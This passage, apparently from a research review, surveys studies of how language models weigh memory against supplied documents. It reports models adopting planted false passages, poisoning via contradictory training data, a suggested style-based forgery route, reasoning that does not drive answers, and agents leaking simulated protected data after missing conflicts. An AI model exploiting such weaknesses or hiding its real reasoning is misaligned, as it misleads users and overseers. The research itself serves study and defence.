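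Both methods have the model choose between its memory and its document, which doesn't help if both are wrong. *Navigating Unreliable Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with a program called MACR. It first estimates the model's confidence with a version of semantic entropy. If confidence is high, MACR has the model write down what it remembers as an additional text. Otherwise, it searches for more documents. Three agents then work through all the texts. One derives explicit rules from them, another looks for conflicts, and the third resolves those conflicts. Peng and colleagues report that MACR significantly outperformed earlier methods. It is also one of the few proposals that would search for more evidence when neither the model's memory nor its document is reliable.

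### Training on reasoning about conflicts

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* compared fixed rules, which pick an answer based on the model's confidence, with letting the model reason about that confidence in words. Both did much better than just adding the document to the input, and reasoning did better than rules in the stronger models of 2024. A prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. Preference training on this kind of reasoning could improve the results further.

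Huang and colleagues found that TRACE, their method of training on debates, was particularly effective when the documents contradicted one another. They attribute this to the debates, which contain competing answers and the moments when the model switched between them. They think TRACE did less well on partly relevant documents because finding and connecting the right paragraphs is difficult. The debates may matter less than Huang and colleagues suggest, since the penalty for stopping early contributed more to TRACE's average score.

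Most of the reinforcement learning methods that balance memory against text reward only the final answer, so the model may reach it in any way that works. The GRACE experiments showed that the reasoning can become less faithful under this kind of training, so developers who want to rely on the reasoning have to train for faithfulness separately.

### Whether the reasoning drives the answer

A model might settle on an answer first and then write five steps that lead to it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues changed the written reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. They inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" and had the model give its final answer from there. They then calculated

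sensitivity = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If the answer depends on the reasoning, accuracy should fall sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0% with the five steps, a sensitivity of 64%, but only from 63.7% to 61.1% with general step-by-step reasoning, a sensitivity of 4%. This fits the earlier result that general reasoning hardly changed Gemini's accuracy.

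For the three Claude models, by contrast, the inserted sentence made almost no difference. Their sensitivities were between −3% and 7%, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better with the sentence than without it. The five steps had still raised all three models' accuracy on the altered items by 2 to 5 points, to between 80.6% and 82.0%, so the steps apparently helped without the final answer depending on their content.

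Chen and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the longer output or the format may have helped, or that Claude's training makes it respond differently to multi-step prompts. The Claude models may also have noticed that the inserted sentence contradicted the rest of the page and ignored it. Low sensitivity would then be a sign of careful reasoning, but the test can't distinguish this from reasoning that didn't affect the answer. The gains were also small, and each came from a single run. Claude started higher, between 76% and 79% with ordinary RAG, perhaps because Gemini had written the false passages and they were less convincing to other models.

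Gemini's result is also hard to interpret. The inserted sentence makes a false claim about the conflict, but it also works as an instruction to trust the document, which Gemini may have followed. Chen and colleagues also tried cutting the reasoning short after step 2, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. That is below the 44.7% Gemini scored with no document, so the cut probably disrupted the format of the answer as well as the reasoning. A cleaner test would change only a fact, for example by replacing "Germany" with another country in step 2.

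Reading the reasoning can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. Huo and colleagues present a case in which the question is what position Paul Eugène Gillon "currently or formerly" held. One source described an appointment in Norway in 2010, and the other a recent one in France. Micro-Act correctly concluded that he was a French politician. It argued, among other things, that the recent appointment was more likely because someone appointed in 2010 would have been in office for a very long time. But the question also covers former positions, so this is no reason to prefer France, and the argument looks like a justification found afterwards.

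### Conflicts that models notice but do not mention

Newer models often reason unprompted before they answer. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of the conflict in the reasoning and the reply of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model read a false document, gave a short justification and chose an option. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict, although every case involved one.

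The conflict appeared considerably more often in the reasoning of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen than in their justifications. Many chat programs hide the reasoning by default, so users would miss conflicts that appear only there. Claude Sonnet 5's justifications, by contrast, raised conflicts that were absent from its reasoning. The visible reasoning is evidently an incomplete record of what influenced the answer.

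All five models were much more likely to keep the right answer when their justification mentioned the conflict. This doesn't prove that mentioning it helps, because an implausible falsehood is easier both to notice and to reject. When Luo and colleagues put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

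Some models, most visibly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes flagged the conflict but followed the document anyway. Prescribed steps seem most likely to help in these cases, and can help less when the model never detects the conflict. Luo and colleagues didn't use any special prompt, so we don't know how much one would help these models.

Asking a model directly whether a document is credible, as step 4 does in effect, may not be enough. Luo and colleagues saw models rate a document as fully plausible when asked to judge it, then object to the same document when asked to use it in a task.

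An agent that misses a conflict can act on it before anyone reads its reasoning. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, in simulated multi-turn tasks. The models had to correct false facts, notice when details about a person's identity didn't match, and deal with information from different times. None did all of this reliably, and some of the conflicts they missed led to wrong tool calls or releases of simulated protected data.

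## What models learn from contradictory training data

Prompts and debates change how a model uses its memory, but that memory comes from training data that often contradicts itself. Developers want to know which version of a fact a model will give if it was trained on two and must answer without a supplied document. They also want to know whether the training data can teach the model to resolve later conflicts well.

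### Training on true and false passages together

Su and colleagues used the passages in ConflictBank to contaminate models' memories. They took open models that had finished their main training and trained them on another 1.06 billion tokens of these passages. In a control run, all the passages were true. In the other runs, the ratio of true to conflicting passages was 2:1, 1:1 or 2:3. The models then answered multiple-choice questions without a document to consult.

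When one-third of the text was conflicting, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% in one model and 37.6% in another, and larger proportions of conflicting text lowered it further. The paper is inconsistent about which models these were, since its description of the set-up lists Qwen1.5 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but the results are for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The 37.6% figure is therefore for Mistral, while the 41.5% figure could be for either Llama model.

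The models showed little sign of filtering out the false versions, since the losses were larger than the share of conflicting text. They had few clues for telling true passages from false ones, because Llama 3 70B had written both in the same three styles. Part of the loss may have other causes. Every run used the same number of tokens, so adding conflicting text reduced the amount of true text. A model that learned about both of Anne Hathaway's awards could also reasonably name the Hugo.

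When the true passage came before the question, the models gave the original answer as often as the control did, no matter how much conflicting text they had trained on. The passage did not repair the models' contradictory memory, but Su and colleagues conclude that retrieval can make up for it. However, the models followed false passages just as readily. Qwen1.5 4B followed a single false passage 97.5% of the time after training on true text alone, and 98.4% of the time after training on the 2:1 mixture.

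It is unclear whether contradictory training data makes a model more receptive to documents in general. The increase in Qwen was less than one point, and Augenstein reports a result that suggests the opposite. In her group's DynamicQA dataset, documents had less effect on answers about facts that change or depend on viewpoint, where the training data should disagree most, than on answers about facts that never change.

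### Two versions inside one model

When a model gives the original answer less often, the false version may have replaced the true one, or the model may now store both. *Where Knowledge Collides* investigates this with 2,000 invented people. Half have one biography each, and the other half have two that differ only in the university or employer they name. The university and company names are random words, so nothing the models learned earlier could favour either version.

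The researchers trained GPT-2 XL, OPT 2.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B on these biographies, then had them complete sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of". For the people with two biographies, the models gave the version from the second biography in roughly half of the 1,000 cases. When nothing distinguishes two claims, models are apparently about equally likely to give either one.

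To find where the versions compete, the researchers trained another copy of each model without the second biographies. They compared the copies with the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew more confident at the same pace until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained on one version of each fact became nearly certain, while the copy trained on both became less certain as probability shifted to the competing answer. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

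The researchers then tried to switch the model's answer from the second version to the first. When a model gave the second version, they replaced some of its internal activity with activity from the copy that had learned only the first. They did this for a whole attention layer, and then for the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the second version. In another test, they amplified the 30 heads that most supported the first version. The table shows how often the answer switched, for invented people and then for real facts from DynamicQA.

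| Model | One layer replaced | 30 heads replaced | 30 heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% / 14% | 68% / 48% | 96% / 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% / 43% | 81% / 53% | 92% / 57% |
| OPT 2.7B | 67% / 30% | 98% / 61% | 99% / 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% / 27% | 92% / 35% | 84% / 48% |

These results show that both versions remain in the model, since strengthening one version's heads can bring it back. This worked even better when the researchers left out heads that supported both versions, succeeding in at least 97% of the invented cases and 56% to 87% of the real ones. Heads that supported only one version were rarer for real facts, probably because the real names had already appeared in many other training texts.

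The researchers found no general mechanism for settling conflicts. They looked for attention heads that mattered in at least half of the invented cases and replaced only those. This switched 5% to 52% of the answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real facts. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two versions and that the stronger signal determines the answer. However, their search was coarse and covered only attention heads, while other components also help store facts.

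The location of the conflict is less certain than the high success rates suggest, because activity copied from the last few layers of a model that has learned only one answer may simply contain that answer. To correct a model with these interventions, a developer would also need to know which version is true, because someone has to choose which heads to strengthen.

### Newspapers against novels

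Real texts differ in ways that could lead a model to favor one of two conflicting claims. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style is one of them. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. Olivia Hamilton, for example, was born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper version and in Paris in 1803 in the novel version, which begins "Once upon a time." Each version appeared in five wordings, so neither appeared more often.

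After training Llama 2 7B on both versions, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a short statement of each. The table shows how often the model favoured the version in the first style named, with 50% meaning no preference.

| Styles compared | Birth date | Average over five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 80.1% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 75.5% | 61.8% |
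| Newspaper against social media | 77.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 74.5% | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 76.0% | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 52.9% | 50.2% |

The preference for formal text was strong for birth dates but much weaker for other facts. For employers, no style scored above about 60%. The newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time when the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so its advantage did not come from the statements resembling newspaper text. They did not report a similar check for spelling, so the misspelled biographies may have lost because "hiyer edukashun" is harder to connect with a correctly spelled statement.

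Pythia 6.9B had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media (77.3%), and two Chinese models tested in Chinese had preferences similar to Llama's. The preference was stronger in larger Pythia models.

Li and colleagues think models learn to favour styles whose claims usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added unsourced biographies, most of which agreed with the first group. For others, they included only one biography from each group. If the model favoured the first group's biographies of these people, it must have learned to do so from how often that group agreed with the unsourced biographies.

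When both groups of sources had equal support, the model's preference stayed near 50%, and it rose as the support became more lopsided. The same thing happened when the only difference between sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The researchers also removed the preference for newspaper style by adding biographies that supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed it by adding biographies that supported the novels by nine to one.

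The majority claim in training data can also be out of date. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined facts for which four open models could produce the newer answer if the prompt included a time cue. Without the cue, the models preferred the older answer in 4% to 10% of cases. The rate was lowest in the smallest model, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain the problem. Older answers have had more time to accumulate mentions, which may be why the models sometimes prefer them.

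### Learning which source to believe

A model that has learned to trust a source might also learn more from that source later. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with aliases for famous people. For example, the definition "xyz Cleopatra" means that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition starts with one of two tags, which are random strings that represent a reliable and an unreliable source.

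In the first stage, Pythia 2.8B trained on definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always matched definitions with the reliable tag (for example, "xyz" was a queen) and never matched those with the unreliable tag. If "abc" supposedly stood for Socrates, the answer to a question might be that "abc" lived in the United Kingdom.

In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which definitions were right. It later answered questions about aliases with the reliable tag better than those about aliases with the unreliable tag. The tags were meaningless before training, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

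When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. The model may have learned to distrust the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. But when the researchers merged the two stages, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. On these direct questions, the tags made a difference only if the person's name came last in the definition.

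Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare their tags to the difference between Wikipedia and the forum 4chan. The same kind of learning may explain the preference for governments and newspapers that Schuster and colleagues found in models' answers, though nobody has traced that preference to the training data.

### How training data sets the balance between memory and text

Contradictions in training data may also affect whether a model later trusts its memory or its document. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They varied the data in three steps:

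- **Repetition.** When each fact appeared once per document, the models memorized facts but never learned to read them from the input. When each document stated its facts twice in different words, they learned to do both. In a conflict, however, they always followed the text, even if they were very sure of their memory.
- **Inconsistency.** The researchers then changed 1% of the facts in the first statement and left the second correct. As training went on, the models came to prefer their memory.
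- **Skew.** Finally, some people appeared very often and most only rarely, as in real text. The models then relied on memory for the people they had met most often and on the text for the rarest.

The second step works because a model that predicts the second statement by copying the first will be wrong 1% of the time. Once the model remembers a person's facts with more than 99% accuracy, it predicts better from memory. Copying still works better for people who rarely appear in the training data.

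Inconsistency had a drawback, because models that seldom needed to read the text gradually lost the ability to find answers in it. The table shows how often, at the end of training, they could find the answer in a text about an unfamiliar person.

| Facts changed | Everyone appears equally often | Some people appear far more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

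Skew prevented most of the loss because the models kept encountering people they hadn't memorized. But skew alone wasn't enough, because without any inconsistency in the training data, the models followed the text almost regardless of how confident they were.

Kim and colleagues warn that removing every repetition and contradiction from training data may produce models that handle conflicts badly. The table shows that the useful amount of inconsistency is small. The models' memory was reliable in this experiment because the researchers had kept nearly all the training data correct. If the data were mostly wrong about a subject, the same process would teach a model to keep its errors.

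Published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show a similar sequence in real text. Pythia 6.9B first learned to follow its input and later came to rely more on memory than on input. Larger Pythia models ended up relying on memory more than smaller ones. This agrees with Fouilhé and colleagues, who found across 31 models that models tended to answer from memory more often when they were larger or when the question was about something mentioned more frequently.

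Later training can quickly reverse the habit. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Tulu, a collection of instructions with suitable responses. In conflicts, Pythia 6.9B's share of answers from memory fell from 87% to 18%, and OLMo 7B's fell from 55% to 21%. They attribute the drop to instruction data that encourages models to follow the text they are given. Fouilhé and colleagues, however, found that the effect of post-training differed between model families.

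Developers can also use post-training data to adjust how much a model relies on memory rather than the text it is given. Kim and colleagues trained their small models for 500 more steps on data about 1,000 people, after 16,000 steps of original training. Clean data made a model rely less on memory. When 1% to 10% of the facts in the data were changed, a model that had always followed the text began to rely more on memory, especially where it was confident. Developers may therefore be able to get the balance they want without rebuilding the original training data.

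### Truth and its usual signs

In all these experiments, models learned to favour whatever had agreed with the rest of their data. This often leads them to the truth, since newspapers, for example, check more facts than novelists do. But models learn to rely on features that mark text as reliable, such as a tag, and can keep relying on them when they are misleading. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this by making their tags slightly unreliable. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training questions contained the evidence to correct both.

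A forger could exploit this by writing in the style of a newspaper. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also worry about common false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, because many texts repeating the same error look like independent support for it.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests why models often prefer the right answer even when it is no more frequent than the wrong ones. Learning to predict text is a form of compression, and regularities take less space than exceptions. Correct sums all follow the rules of arithmetic, whereas careless mistakes have to be memorized one by one. A false system with consistent rules would compress just as well, so on this account training would not filter it out. ConflictBank's false passages are closer to a consistent false system than to careless mistakes, since the false versions of a fact all name the same wrong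 answer. This may be another reason the models absorbed so many of them.

The paper also warns that a common way of measuring this preference can show one where none exists. Suppose half of the texts give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among five wrong ones. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The right answer wins every comparison with a single wrong one, although the model has no preference for truth. Comparing the right answer with all the wrong ones combined avoids this error, because they also total 50%.

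Experiments on invented people leave out much of the evidence that might help a model find the truth. A false claim about a real person usually conflicts with other facts, such as the dates of a war or the age of a university. Random biographies have no such connections. In the newspaper version of her biography, for example, Olivia Hamilton was born in 2012 and studied wildlife biology at Stanford, although she would have been 12 when the study appeared. The experiments can therefore show that style and past agreement influence a model when it has little other evidence, but not how strongly they would influence it against a large body of related facts.

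It is also uncertain how leading models would behave. The preferences for formal style and for reliable tags both grew with model size, so they may well be stronger in leading models, but larger models have also learned more facts that could expose a false claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test their explanation by changing the data in a model's original training. They briefly fine-tuned their models on the conflicting biographies, whereas the conflicting claims in a leading model's training data are scattered through trillions of tokens. Repeating the experiments at that scale would require control over the training data, which few researchers outside the large companies have.

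## Whether results on generated conflicts carry over to real documents and other tasks

Experiments with invented people are easy to control, but users don't ask about such people. Most of the other conflicts so far are also artificial, because a program or a model took a fact that the tested model knew and wrote something that contradicted it. In ordinary use, it is probably more common for the model to be wrong or out of date and for a genuine document to correct it. The task can also differ from the usual test question. For example, users ask for summaries, and developers have models grade other models' answers.

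### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested the reverse case, using unedited passages that are right where the model's memory is wrong. One question is what disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The model answers malaria from memory, but the passage correctly reports cholera.

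The researchers found such cases by putting six existing question sets through three stages:

1. The model answers every question without a document.
2. A program removes the questions on which there is no conflict. One classifier drops answers that mean the same as the correct one. An entailment model then drops answers that the passage supports, such as one that is too broad to count as correct but isn't false.
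3. The model answers the remaining questions again with the passage in front of it. It can correct its answer, keep it, or change it to something else that is wrong.

For Llama 2 7B, this left 6,916 of the 12,836 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows how often three of the models kept their wrong answer after reading a passage with the right one.

| Question set | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
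|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 6.2% | 12.0% |

Mistral 7B stayed between 0.1% and 3.3%. Rates were highest on the two quiz sets, SearchQA and TriviaQA, where the models got most answers right without help. The few remaining questions may include a larger share with faulty answer keys, and a model that keeps its answer when the key is faulty could be right.

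About a fifth of the answers changed to something else that was marked wrong. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of these answers from Mixtral. About two-thirds were in the wrong format, were other correct answers, or were right where the answer key was wrong.

When the researchers dropped the filter and accepted only exact matches, the share of kept answers rose to between 2% and 9%, depending on the question set. Under exact matching, a model that writes "three" where the key has "3" appears to start with a wrong answer and keep it after reading the passage.

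Kortukov and colleagues contrast these low rates with the much higher ones that Longpre and colleagues measured, and conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. They may well be right, but the two studies differ in many ways. Longpre and colleagues tested T5 models trained on such questions. Kortukov and colleagues tested chat models and told them to answer from the passage, using a prompt chosen from 30 wordings for its accuracy. Their passages were genuine, so they contained no leftover clues pointing to another answer. The models' beliefs were also wrong, and many were probably weak, since a model is more likely to be wrong about things that rarely appear in its training data.

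The test also covers only correction, so a program that simply copied names from its passages would do very well on it.

### When the old answer is also in the document

In the rare failures, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage more often than in conflicts overall. For example, when asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model answered Beyoncé, and it kept that answer when given a passage explaining that Coldplay headlined the show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Depending on the question set, between 32% and 88% of the wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept also appeared in the passage, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts.

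Kortukov and colleagues called this parametric bias and tested it in two ways. First, they blanked out the start of the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the passage. On Natural Questions, this halved the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept, from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the share of right answers didn't rise. The model mostly gave a different wrong answer instead, so poor reading must be part of the problem.

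In the second test, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the words "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept its wrong answer 12.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 3.3% of the time, up from 1.7%. The researchers point out that the label would stop a human reader from making this mistake. But they didn't try adding a different wrong answer, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the model's memory. An easily distracted model might repeat any name it reads just before the question.

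Whatever the cause, the problem is likely to occur in practice. An article about an office often lists its former holders, and an outdated model will give one of them when it answers from memory. Kortukov and colleagues checked this with FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The models' answers from memory appeared on the web page containing the correct answer in 23% to 34% of cases, and 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong. Entity substitution can't reproduce this failure if it replaces every mention of the old answer, as Longpre and colleagues' program does.

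### Five models against one sentence

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested models on false text in its simplest form, a single sentence such as "The director of X is Y." For each of 450 questions from PopQA, the sentence gave a wrong answer of the right type. The models read the sentence and then the question.

In a second version, the prompt first stated the answer the model had given without the sentence. In a third, the model's answer appeared in one turn of the conversation and the sentence in the next. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

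| Model | Sentence alone | Reminded of its answer | Answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

A one-sentence claim with no supporting detail changed nearly every answer. When Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, it rarely accepted a bare claim, but they had also given it a full passage supporting the opposing answer. Here, nothing in the input contradicted the claim. Some of the claims were absurd, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected one that named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived almost four thousand years ago, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

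The paper attributes the lower figures in the last column to commitment, meaning that a model sticks to an answer it has already given. But the prompt in that version, unlike the other two, also announced that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in about a quarter of these cases, so its drop doesn't mean that it usually stuck to its answer from memory.

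Well-known facts were harder to overturn. The study ranked the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the version with an earlier turn, GPT-5.5 adopted 95% of the false answers about the least-viewed third and 71% of those about the most-viewed third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same difference, and for Llama 4 Maverick the share fell from 85% to 54%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it barely changed. The study also counted how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry, as a sign of unsettled facts, but the count didn't help predict the answers. Most of the questions concern facts that never change, such as who directed a film, so a link with edits would be more likely to show up on questions about facts that do change.

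The models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so adopting the false answer didn't always mean giving up a right one. When reminded of its answer, Llama 4 Maverick switched in 83% of cases where it had been wrong and 57% of cases where it had been right. This difference supports the suspicion that the models tested by Kortukov and colleagues switched so easily partly because the filter had removed the questions they could answer correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference, but three of them switched almost every time.

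### What the instruction changes

The largest effect in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* came from the wording of the task. For 100 of the questions, one prompt told the models to use only the document, and another told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Both prompts came with the same false sentence. With the first prompt, all five models gave the false answer every time. With the second, the rate was 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

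The commercial models could evidently still recall and use the right answers, so their near-total compliance with a lone sentence is weak evidence of which answer they treated as correct. If a user names a film's director and then asks who directed it, repeating the name is a reasonable guess at what the user wants. Many older tests leave the same doubt because their prompts tell the model to answer from the text, which measures whether it follows instructions as well as whether it treats the text as reliable.

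The paper suggests that developers could protect their systems by instructing models to check unverified claims against their own knowledge, but it didn't test this against attackers. Every sentence in the experiment was false, so the results also don't show how many true corrections a model would reject under such an instruction.

### The same conflict in five tasks

*Task Matters* varies the task more systematically. It starts from questions on which existing sources disagree. For example, in one passage most people in the village of Kodimunai fish for a living, while another lists fields such as IT, medicine and trading. The program asks the model about each answer in several wordings and keeps the question only if the model consistently accepts one and rejects the other. The passage for the rejected answer then serves as a plausible contradiction, and GPT-4o writes an implausible one.

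The model receives these passages in five tasks:

- **Copying**: extract the sentence that answers the question.
- **Text only**: answer from the passage and ignore its own knowledge.
- **Memory only**: answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage.
- **Both**: combine the passage with its own knowledge and give both answers.
- **Two passages**: read one passage for each answer and report both answers.

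The table gives Qwen2.5 14B's scores on the first three. The copying scores are F1 scores, which give credit for partial overlap, and the others are percentages of correct answers. "Explained" means GPT-4o had added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Plausible and explained | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
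| Copying | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Text only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Memory only | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |

Conflict didn't affect copying, but it lowered accuracy on both of the other tasks, which means that the model used the source it had been told not to use, whether that was its memory or the text. The model had trouble following implausible passages when it should have followed them, and ignoring plausible ones when it should have ignored them.

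Adding an explanation to the passage made the models rely more on the text. As a result, four of the five open models improved on the text-only task, but all five got worse on the memory-only task. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with an explanation helped about as much on the text-only task and interfered less with the models' use of memory. The explanations were part of the passage, so these results don't concern a model's own reasoning.

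GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty as the smaller models. On the memory-only task, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. This seems inconsistent with how easily GPT-5.5 ignored a false sentence when told to. Both the models and the texts differ, and a genuine passage on the subject is harder to dismiss than a sentence with a random name in it. Instructions that work on crude conflicts may therefore work less well on realistic ones. More forceful instructions made little difference to Mistral 7B, whose score on plausible contradictions in the memory-only task stayed between 15% and 23%.

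However, the scoring probably exaggerates the loss. Both answers about Kodimunai are acceptable according to the sources, so a model that changes its answer after reading a good passage hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The prompt also allowed the model to choose more than one option, but choosing both would have counted as wrong.

### Models as judges

Marking answers against an answer key is another task in which a model should follow the text it is given rather than its own knowledge. Researchers use models for this because strict string matching rejects too many good answers, but a model's own knowledge may conflict with the key. In one example from *Task Matters*, a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the correct answer according to the passage was yes. GPT-4o marked a response that repeated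 the passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 such examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale, with 13 judges. They replaced the right answer in the key with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible alternative from GPT-5. For a question about a goalkeeper, they changed the key from Gianluigi Buffon to either Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, or Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Each judge then graded one answer that matched the key and one that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. The instructions defined a correct answer as one that agreed with the key.

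The losses were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows how often the judges marked correctly with the original answer key and with the altered one.

| Judge | Random wrong key | Plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking mode | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
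| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the key. The cause seems to be memory rather than trouble following the instructions, because the judges marked reliably when the altered key happened to match the answer they would have given themselves. They also made more mistakes on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which fits other tests in which well-known facts were harder to override.

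Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that larger models don't overcome, but in their own results GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and Qwen3 30B did much better in its thinking mode. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step was less reliable. With random keys on SciQ, its loss grew from 49 to 66 points because the reasoning brought in more information from its training. With plausible keys, the loss shrank from 22 to 18 points.

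Weak judges could also have distorted research on knowledge conflicts. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4o grade answers about altered Natural Questions passages. If the answer key contained the altered answers, GPT-4o may have rejected many responses that followed the passage. The published scores of 47% to 65% would then be too low, although the ranking of the methods could still be right. Researchers who grade answers based on false documents are safer using a recent reasoning model as the judge, or first testing their judge on altered answer keys.

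### Methods outside the situation they were built for

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked in *UniKnow* whether a method designed for one situation works in others. They distinguished four situations, according to whether the model's memory, the supplied text, both or neither contained an answer.

| | The text has an answer | The text is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory has an answer** | Follow the text | Answer from memory |
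| **Memory has no answer** | Follow the text | Decline to answer |

The researchers asked each question ten times without a document. They counted the answer as known if at least seven replies were right and as unknown if none were, and excluded questions with one to six right replies from the four situations. Irrelevant passages were either random or the best search results that didn't contain the answer. The tests covered seven question sets and open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families with up to 14 billion parameters.

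Each existing method handled some cases poorly. RetRobust, which trains a model to ignore irrelevant passages, did well at answering from memory when the passage was irrelevant, as did COIECD, a relative of context-aware decoding, and the knowledge-aware fine-tuning of Li and colleagues. But with all three, the model tended to make up an answer when neither the passage nor its memory contained one. Models trained with RetRobust also followed a text less reliably when it contradicted something they knew than when it added something new. Methods that told or trained the model to decline often made it decline even when it knew the answer.

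Kim and colleagues then trained models on all four situations in equal parts, using 4,000 question-passage pairs. This gave the best average, but the models were still too cautious. Varied training passages mainly helped the models learn when to decline. Without the altered passages in training, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 69% to 67%, but the share of questions it either answered correctly or declined fell from 88% to 70%.

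In their results, models failed to follow the text much more often when they could answer the question without it than when they couldn't. Tests on real documents will therefore make following the text look easier than it is if they include only questions the model gets wrong on its own.

UniKnow covers four situations, but none of them tests whether a model can resist false text. Its scoring treats the supplied text as correct, even though the conflicting passages are altered copies containing an answer from Llama 3 70B. A model that knew the true answer and kept to it would be marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues count that behaviour as a success, so the method that did best on UniKnow might do badly on their tests.

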